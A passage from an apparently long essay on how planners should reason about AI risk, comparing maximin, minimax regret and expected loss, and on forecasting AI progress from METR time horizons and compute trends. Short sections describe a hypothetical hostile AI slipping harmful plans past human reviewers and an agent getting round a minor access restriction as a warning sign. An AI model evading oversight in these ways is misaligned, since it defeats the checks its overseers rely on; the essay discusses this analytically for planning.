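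No government can find out in advance which it will be, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. The attacker can test its sensors and run simulations as quickly as it likes, but it can't run the most important test without starting the war. Luuk's model doesn't include this kind of experimental bottleneck.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible route. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach. An attack on those networks might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining weapons. AI can find flaws in digital systems very quickly, and the interview took place in November 2025, before AI agents drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux. Even so, testing an attack on a real nuclear network could start a war. Some countries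 also have arrangements for retaliating when their leaders are out of contact. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister.

Other arguments in the interview depend on politics rather than physics. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and it lost wars to technologically weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These examples show that technological superiority doesn't automatically give a country political control, but they are weaker evidence about what a future leader would do with a first strike that seemed certain to work.

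*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike a real danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a state may become vulnerable for a time if AI improves faster than countries can adapt their forces. The state may not notice, because a rival can use AI to analyse satellite data it already has without building anything visible. But the rival would also have to work the new capability into its plans and trust it with the country's survival, which usually takes much longer than the technical advance.

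The physical limits on finding submarines favour stability only if governments believe in them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in their nuclear systems in dangerous ways. A government that wrongly thought AI had made its submarines easy to find might let local commanders launch on their own authority, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack.

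## Should planners assume the worst even if it is unlikely?

Planners can accept that training, physics and limited access will probably constrain AI, and still act as if nothing will, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. They are then using the assumption that AI is unconstrained as a rule for making decisions, so evidence that it is a poor forecast doesn't refute it. Critics have to look at the decisions it leads to, which may protect against one disaster while making another more likely. A government that plans to fire its missiles at the first warning, for example, is less likely to lose them in a surprise attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm.

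### Three policies and four rules

Suppose a government must choose a policy before it knows whether advanced AI will be constrained. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Broad restriction of AI development causes a loss of 10 units whatever happens, mostly in missed benefits. Targeted safeguards against known dangers cause a loss of 2, plus another 100 if AI proves unconstrained. A layered policy, which adds monitoring and emergency plans to the safeguards, causes a loss of 4, plus another 20 if AI proves unconstrained. Let p be the probability that AI proves unconstrained.

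| Policy | Loss if AI is constrained | Loss if AI is unconstrained | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted safeguards | 2 | 102 | 2 + 100p | 92 |
| Layered policy | 4 | 24 | 4 + 20p | 14 |
| Broad restriction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A government that minimises expected loss chooses targeted safeguards if p is below 0.025, the layered policy if p is between 0.025 and 0.3, and restriction if p is higher.

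Maximin selects the option whose worst result is the highest. It is the rule Brooks called minimax, stated in benefits instead of losses. The worst results here are 102, 24 and 10, so maximin selects restriction, whether p is 90% or one in a billion.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in world s, the regret is

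L(a, s) − min L(b, s)

where the minimum runs over every available policy b. The government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If AI is constrained, targeted safeguards would have been best, so restriction has a regret of 8. If AI is unconstrained, restriction would have been best, so the layered policy has a regret of 14 and the safeguards have a regret of 92. Minimax regret therefore also picks restriction, whatever p is. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Savage proposed this rule in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic.

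*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. Both choose restriction here because the loss from restricting is fairly small. If that loss were 20, maximin would still choose restriction, since the layered policy's worst loss is 24. But restriction's largest regret would rise to 18 and the layered policy's would fall to 4, so minimax regret would choose the layered policy. Minimax regret makes this switch once the loss from restriction exceeds 13.

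*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Minimax regret can still lead to strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 climate-economy models from published work, used them to generate policies, and ranked the policies by their largest regret. The ranking favoured faster emissions cuts.

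In robust decision making, analysts run each proposed policy through many plausible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They look for a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, and they often decide in advance which warning signs would make them change the policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that experts should use several models and work out solutions with the public.

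Suppose the government's advisers agree only that p is between 1% and 20%. For any p in that range, the layered policy's expected loss is at most 1.2 above that of the best policy. The gap can reach 7 for restriction and 14 for targeted safeguards, so the layered policy is clearly the robust choice. If the advisers refuse to rule out any value of p, the largest gaps are 14 for the layered policy, 8 for restriction and 92 for the safeguards, and restriction is again the best choice. But the layered policy beats restriction on this measure if the advisers can agree just that p is below 70%. Quite weak evidence about constraints can therefore change the decision, even if nobody can give a precise probability.

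### Reasons to plan for the worst

Some losses are permanent. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh writes the value of the future as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) S dt

Here u(c) is the welfare people get from consumption c at time t, ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, and E is the average over possible futures. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. If welfare were otherwise constant and the discount rate were 2%, a disaster that halved welfare for the next ten years would destroy about 9% of the total, while extinction today would destroy all of it.

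Because extinction is irreversible, planners have good reason to assign it a very large loss, but they can do that within an expected-loss calculation. Irreversibility supports maximin only if planners also can't estimate the probability of extinction.

Another reason is that an adversary, unlike chance, looks for weak points. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out that planners with a limited budget should spend it where each dollar does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable site if the threat is an adversary.

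Suppose a storm or an attack would do damage of 50 at either of two ports, and the government has a budget of 10 to protect them. Each unit of money prevents damage of 3 at the first port or 2 at the second. If a storm is equally likely to hit either port, the government should spend everything on the first, which brings the average damage down to 35. But an attacker would then strike the second port and do damage of 50. Spending 4 on the first port and 6 on the second limits the damage to 38 wherever the attacker strikes.

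An AI system with hostile aims would be this kind of adversary. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an online essay, presents a hypothetical case in which ten clever people check such a system's plans for hidden dangers. The system would probably find a harmful plan that they missed, so they could take little comfort from the fact that most possible plans are harmless.

The essay treats training differently. A training method has no aim of producing a hostile system, so the chance of getting one depends on how common hostile systems are among those it might produce. If half of them were safe, the chance of a safe one would be 50%. Applying worst-case reasoning to training as well as to safeguards treats the training method as an enemy. It makes more sense to estimate how likely training is to produce a hostile system, and to design the safeguards as if it had.

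The third reason is that the probabilities may be impossible to estimate. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify because nothing like it has happened before. Regularities in today's models might not help either. *AI Neorealism*, an essay on AI safety, does not rely on the inductive biases of current networks, because these biases may change abruptly as networks grow. It instead makes a "quasi-worst-case assumption" about what training will produce. Even under this assumption, people might still be able to constrain a very powerful model by hiding facts about the world from it.

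Cryptographers have long designed systems as if an eavesdropper could read every message. They don't think this is usually true, but a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. This is a sensible way to design a safeguard, and it imposes little burden when the safeguard is software. The same reasoning is a weaker argument for restricting a whole industry, because the restriction burdens society even if the danger never appears.

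### When is maximin reasonable?

In "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises strong forms of the precautionary principle, which he describes as advice to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm until clear evidence shows the step is safe. But drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Sunstein defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, in narrower cases. Rawls thought the rule plausible when three conditions hold: people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

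Sunstein recommends comparing the stakes even when the probabilities are unknown. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, makes most sense if one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far larger gains, and caution doesn't itself require large sacrifices. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A planner following maximin would ban it, which seems foolish if the country could easily absorb the loss.

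In the three-policy example, choosing restriction over targeted safeguards loses 8 if AI is constrained and saves 92 if it isn't, so Sunstein's test supports restriction. Choosing restriction over the layered policy loses 6 and saves 14 in the same two cases, and the test gives no clear answer. A government that considers only the two extreme policies will therefore find maximin more attractive than it should.

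Sunstein also thinks that completely unknown probabilities are rare in regulation. Officials can often give a range, such as 1% to 5%. With that range for p, restriction would never minimise expected loss in the example, though officials still couldn't choose between the other two policies. He warns that a society facing hundreds of conceivable catastrophes might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for severe harms that were 90% likely. Yet he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe's probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he thinks AI may be such a case.

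### Worst-case thinking and ignorance

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects worst-case thinking more completely in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He objects that people who reason this way consider only half of the costs and benefits, and unfairly require anyone who proposes an action to prove that a nightmare is impossible. He adds that such reasoning can support any position or its opposite, and that it "validates ignorance" by turning attention from what people know to what they can imagine.

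The complaint about losses and benefits applies to careless versions of the rule. Maximin does count the loss of 10 from restriction, and minimax regret also counts the benefits a policy gives up. The complaint about ignorance is harder to answer. Under maximin, a discovery that makes the unconstrained world a thousand times less likely does not change the choice. Only a discovery that rules that world out can do so, and experiments on trained models can almost never rule it out.

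Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that most of Schneier's examples, such as terrorism and flights through volcanic ash, involve harms that a society can survive and learn from, unlike extinction. But this is again an argument for giving extinction great weight, and people can do that without ignoring its probability. Schneier also accepts, in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), that inventing disaster scenarios can lead to new insights, and objects only to relying on it too much.

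### Unlimited losses

Planners who use expected loss can reach the same result as maximin if they make the worst loss large enough. Suppose an unconstrained AI causes a loss of X under targeted safeguards and a fifth of X under the layered policy, in addition to the losses from the policies themselves. Restriction is then best whenever p is above 30/X. With X at 100, the threshold is 30%, as before. With X at a million, it is 0.003%. If X is infinite, restriction is best at any probability above zero, whether the loss from restriction itself is 10 or 10,000.

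However, infinite losses don't favour caution. No real restriction is perfect, because someone might build the system in secret. If restriction leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss, its expected loss is infinite too. All three policies then have the same expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of them.

It is better to use finite numbers, which can still justify a lot of spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what Americans pay to reduce ordinary risks of death. The usual estimates imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If that risk were spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of national output every year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most versions of Jones's model, spending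 at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile, even if the model places no value on the welfare of future generations.

This shows that concern about extinction doesn't have to depend on infinite or speculative values. But the result depends on probability. At the same value of life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $10 per person. The result also depends on whether the spending would be effective, and an argument for spending 1% of output on safety research doesn't justify broad restriction. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that appeals to catastrophic risks, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precaution.

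### Restriction could end in disaster too

Maximin picks restriction in the three-policy example only because the example gives restriction no bad outcome. Suppose that in a third possible world, a pandemic arrives that advanced AI would have stopped. The loss in that world is 110 under restriction, 2 under the safeguards and 4 under the layered policy. The worst losses across all three worlds are now 110 for restriction, 102 for the safeguards and 24 for the layered policy, so maximin switches to the layered policy. Minimax regret does the same. Neither rule depends on how likely the pandemic is, whereas a one-in-a-million chance of it would add only 0.0001 to restriction's expected loss.

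Maximin's recommendation depends on which possible worlds the planner considers, and the planner can always imagine another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to avoid probabilities altogether. Dominitz and Manski say that a decision-maker should use a realistic set of possible worlds, though they admit that "realistic" is hard to define. They suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who makes the set too large by disregarding credible information, and they also criticise the opposite mistake of assuming more than the evidence supports. Supporters of maximin often accept a similar limit and consider only credible threats. That is reasonable, but deciding which threats are credible requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

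McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence would give people more time to make it safe, but would also prolong their exposure to other threats that superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to raise it if not. To know which is the case, planners have to compare probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

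In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Under many assumptions, the best choice in his models is to move quickly, accepting even a high chance of catastrophe, and to pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström criticises this conclusion as accelerationist, but agrees with Bostrom that both the benefits and the risks of an action should be weighed.

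Bostrom's argument shows that delay can do irreversible harm, because people die while waiting, but not that this harm is as great as that of extinction, which would also prevent every future life. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a complete judgement would have to include other important factors. Someone who gives much weight to future generations could accept his calculations and still prefer a long delay if it made extinction less likely.

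Some precautions largely avoid the problem because they are useful in almost any future. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. It is hard to see how these measures could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Restricting AI needs a stronger defence because it gives up more and could itself do serious harm.

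## How would forecasting change if AI is constrained?

Most rules for choosing a policy require at least a rough estimate of how likely the dangerous futures are. If AI were unconstrained, forecasters could do little more than list the futures they can imagine. If it is constrained, they can start with its limits and ask how fast those are changing. This method works only where someone has measured past progress and found it reasonably regular.

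### How regular has progress been?

The first well-known regularity came from pretraining. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, roughly its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the computing power C used to train it grows:

L = k C^(−α)

Here k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. In their 2026 review of forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that such "scaling laws" have held over several orders of magnitude, but that the relationship between loss and general intelligence is unclear.

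A smooth fall in error can also look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 74% of the time. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see a sudden jump. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparently sudden abilities turned out to have improved steadily on a finer measure. Some surprises therefore come from the choice of test, and forecasters can avoid them by measuring accuracy on each step.

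METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to practical ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works, and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always completed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

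From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Over three years, a horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 420 hours (eleven weeks of full-time work) at the seven-month rate, and to about 6,100 hours (three years of full-time work) at the four-month rate.

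By early 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed humans on just five of them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that progress remains exponential on some capabilities but that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

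Outside analysts have checked METR's time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so claims about exponential progress or a "big leap" reflect the test as much as the AI.

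The trend in AI test scores is a decent basis for predicting next year's results on similar tests, but a much weaker one for predicting what models will do at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on this index, above the earlier trend. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

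### Computing power

Computing power is easier to forecast than ability because it depends on factories, electricity and money. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing power of all available AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew even faster. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

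If a quantity grows g-fold a year, it grows gⁿ-fold in n years, so small differences between these rates soon become large:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time in months | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 | 16-fold |
| Power of all available chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 | 36-fold |
| Computation to train notable models, since 2010 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 | 80-fold |
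| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 | 97-fold |
| Power of chips sold each quarter, in 2023 | 6-fold | 4.6 | 216-fold |

A forecaster who extrapolated real data from 2023 would expect almost 14 times as much growth over three years as one who extrapolated real data from the period since 2024.

The rates also constrain each other. The computing power used for training has grown faster than the supply of chips is growing now, which can't continue indefinitely. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the computing power that the industry adds in a year. If training kept growing 4.3-fold a year and supply 2.5-fold, in about eight and a half years the largest run would need all the capacity added that year. At least one of the rates has to change before then, and this forecast doesn't require knowing what AI will want or be able to do.

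### Surprises in both directions

Even specialists who follow these trends closely have misjudged them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than 40. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for a faster one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and by March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

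Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress sped up somewhat, and the horizon doubled about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but the very large jump did not happen.

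Long-range forecasts have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a public prediction site, the typical forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. In a large survey of AI researchers, the date for a similar milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. RAND's reviewers take some confidence from different methods all moving in the same direction, but the forecasters were probably all reacting to the same few models, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The steady movement is also a warning, because people who expect to revise a forecast in a known direction ought to revise it now.

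Few long-range forecasts about AI have been resolved, but one about mathematics has. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the first 2.7 times as much as the second (81/30) on this kind of question, and perhaps more, since the proof came so early. One result isn't enough to show that either group is generally good at forecasting.

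### Forecasts that still diverge

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the panel's median expert said 2050 and its median superforecaster 2047.

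Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. When a milestone covers every occupation, a single one where AI lags delays the date. The panel's dates also assume the milestone is reached. An expert who sees an 80% chance of reaching it this century, with 2050 as the median date if that happens, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before the strongest models of 2026. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone requires more skill than the panel's, so differences in definition can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

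Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how far AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its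 successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. If new discoveries had become twice as hard to make, and AI had doubled what each researcher could do, progress would have continued at its old rate even though AI had contributed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that keeping up the present pace may require more automation. Another possibility is that things may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the company has the data.

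### Forecasts that depend on named properties

An overall date for AGI combines many such disagreements in one number. Sarma and colleagues recommend separating them, and identify three disputes behind most of the differences between forecasts: whether larger versions of present systems will be enough, how quickly the economy will absorb AI, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. For each, they ask what observation would change people's minds. For the first, they would check whether training runs costing $10 billion or more produce models that handle really new kinds of problem, rather than just score higher.

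They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. If officials hear that an event has a 20% chance, they still don't know whether anything they do would change it. It is more useful to know how the chance differs between one policy and another. The same method works for constraints. Let C mean that a particular constraint holds and E be the event of interest. Then

P(E) = P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | not C) P(not C)

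Suppose a power company limits what its AI agents can access, and the chance of a serious accident is 1% if the limits hold for the next year and 20% if they fail. With a 90% chance that the limits hold, the overall risk is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the unlikely case in which they fail. The company would therefore learn more by checking how reliable its limits are than by imagining further accidents.

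The company can also decide in advance what would count as a warning. Suppose it has a 60% chance of seeing an agent get round a minor restriction if the limits are failing, and a 5% chance if they are sound. If it sees this happen, the chance that the limits are failing rises from 10% to 57%, and the risk of an accident rises to about 12%. If it doesn't, the risk falls to about 1.8%. If the company instead assumed that AI behaviour is unconstrained, it would learn nothing from the same incident, because it would never have ruled anything out.

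Forecasters could keep a list of such properties, each with a sign that it may be failing:

| Property | Forecast that relies on it | Sign that it may be failing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply grows about 2.5-fold a year | Training runs can't grow 4.3-fold a year for long | Sales stay well above the trend for several quarters |
| AI research still needs people | Progress stays near its recent pace | Capability rises faster with no extra staff or computing power |
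| Misconduct follows patterns set by training | Tests before release catch most serious faults | Users find serious faults of a kind no test covered |
| Physical experiments take time | Medicine advances more slowly than software | Simulations reliably replace clinical trials |

Warning signs need careful wording. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Cotra describes agents that, by March 2026, had already written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system, which would have taken people weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, so planners could disagree about whether the first sign had appeared. To avoid this, they should settle beforehand how much help with the specification is allowed.

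The second sign is harder still, because only the companies know how much of their research AI does. Asking their staff isn't enough. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the result is a good reason to prefer records of work to impressions. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track automation in a standard format and independent institutions to do the forecasting.

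### Cutting down a grid of scenarios

Constraints also help planners who prefer scenarios to probabilities. Suppose they choose five factors and give each three values:

- growth in computing power (slow, as now, fast)
- the share of AI research that AI does (little, half, nearly all)
- how reliably training produces the intended dispositions (poorly, fairly well, very well)
- the access people give AI (narrow, broad, almost unlimited)
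- the number of leading developers (one, a few, many)

Five factors with three possible values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, too many for anyone to study. But AI probably can't do nearly all AI research if people give it only narrow access. Ruling out that pair of values removes 3³ = 27 combinations, since the other three factors can take any values, and leaves 216. Ruling out a pair from two of the other factors would remove 24 more, since 3 of its 27 combinations are already gone. Ruling out a single value, such as slow growth in computing power, would remove 81 of the original 243.

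As with goals, the number of possibilities is a poor guide to their probability, so the planners can't measure how much they have learned by counting combinations. The 27 combinations are 11% of the grid. But if a forecaster had treated the factors as independent, with a 50% chance of narrow access and a 40% chance that AI does nearly all the research, they would have given those combinations a 20% chance.

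The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method on a larger scale in *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits, and in "Big AI" a few companies control capable agents. The others are about diplomacy after a serious incident, an arms race between the United States and China, and a rapid take-off. The five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many lead the field.

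To build its stories, CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Each factor had a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Applying the four exclusions CFG lists leaves 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with advice from 20 experts.

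The exclusions vary in strength. CFG ruled out a state-backed race between the United States and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise make AI such a priority. That is a judgement about politics, and governments could race because they wrongly believed AI had this ability. CFG also ruled out futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others but the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement. If the leading developer is American, those two conditions contradict each other. But if it is Chinese, both could arguably hold, so the exclusion may remove a future that policymakers would want to consider.

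These two exclusions remove 176 combinations. The other two remove a further 126 for a different reason. CFG thought those combinations less useful to policymakers. For example, it dropped the case where anyone can download powerful models but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is sensible when designing an exercise, but reading the surviving scenarios as the likely ones would be a mistake, particularly as CFG chose not to give likelihoods.

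Dated scenarios have the advantage that people can check them. In "Plateau", which CFG finished in April 2025, the largest public models of mid-2026 used well over 10²⁷ calculations in training, and progress had levelled off by the end of the year. In reality, progress continued. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's collection is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for GPT-6 Astra, although about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. The scenario apparently had too much computing power and too little progress, which counts against its assumption that more computing power would bring sharply diminishing returns. CFG gave no probability for the scenario, so nobody can say how badly, if at all, it misjudged the scenario's likelihood.

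### Putting numbers on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* suggests how to add the missing numbers. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the teams repeat the process.

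American terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In one official exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions gave the quantity of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination. No such attack had happened there, but the insurers could work out which buildings and workers they covered.

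The simplest version of the model treats disasters as random events. If N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from disaster i, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose AI accidents of the kinds already seen cost $50 million a year, and underwriters think one imagined disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, and another once in 50 years and cost $5 billion. The imagined disasters add $200 million and $100 million a year to the expected loss, bringing it to $350 million. An analyst who counted only past accidents would estimate one-seventh of that.

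*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. This matters because, as Montgomery and Nelson described, vivid detail makes a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. The underwriters need that detail to have something to price, but they also need enough distance not to be swayed by it.

The plan's weakness is that insurers know what a bomb does to a building but have little comparable knowledge of AI. They might estimate that a disaster will happen once in 200 years when the evidence equally supports once in 20 or once in 2,000, and the expected loss is a hundred times higher at once in 20 than at once in 2,000. The procedure at least lets others see the guess and challenge it. It works best for disasters with familiar damage and an unfamiliar cause, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

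### Room for outcomes nobody listed

Anyone who removes scenarios risks becoming too confident in the ones that are left. A team may spend months on ten futures and forget that it dropped hundreds for convenience. The experts who thought that multiplying large numbers takes at least about n log n steps would have ruled out the faster method that arrived in 2026. The risk is especially high with constraints, because each one gives planners a respectable reason to stop looking.

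Forecasters can guard against an incomplete list by keeping some probability for outcomes that aren't on it. Suppose they give 90% to the 216 remaining combinations together and 10% to "something else". They then observe an event that had a 2% chance under the listed combinations but a 20% chance under something else. The probability of something else rises from 10% to about 53%, and the forecasters know that they need a new list. If they had started with 0%, it would have stayed at 0% whatever happened.

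The right size for the share is hard to estimate. One approach is to count how often past forecasts failed to list the actual outcome. If this happened in 3 of 20 cases, a standard rule for small samples adds one to the first number and two to the second, which gives 4/22, or about 18%. But few long-range AI forecasts have had time to come true or fail, and those that have are mostly about test scores, where surprises are easier to classify. The share for a forecast about superintelligence should probably be larger.

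Forecasters misuse the probability they reserve for unlisted outcomes if they assume that all of those outcomes are catastrophes. They are then assuming again that AI's behaviour is unconstrained, and only adding a number to that assumption. Past surprises have included welcome discoveries as well as new kinds of failure, so forecasters should divide the reserved probability between the two unless they have evidence about which is more likely.

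Forecasters should also record why they removed each scenario. If companies found a way to let AI do nearly all of their research while keeping its access narrow, the forecasters would know which 27 scenarios to put back.

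## How would policy change?

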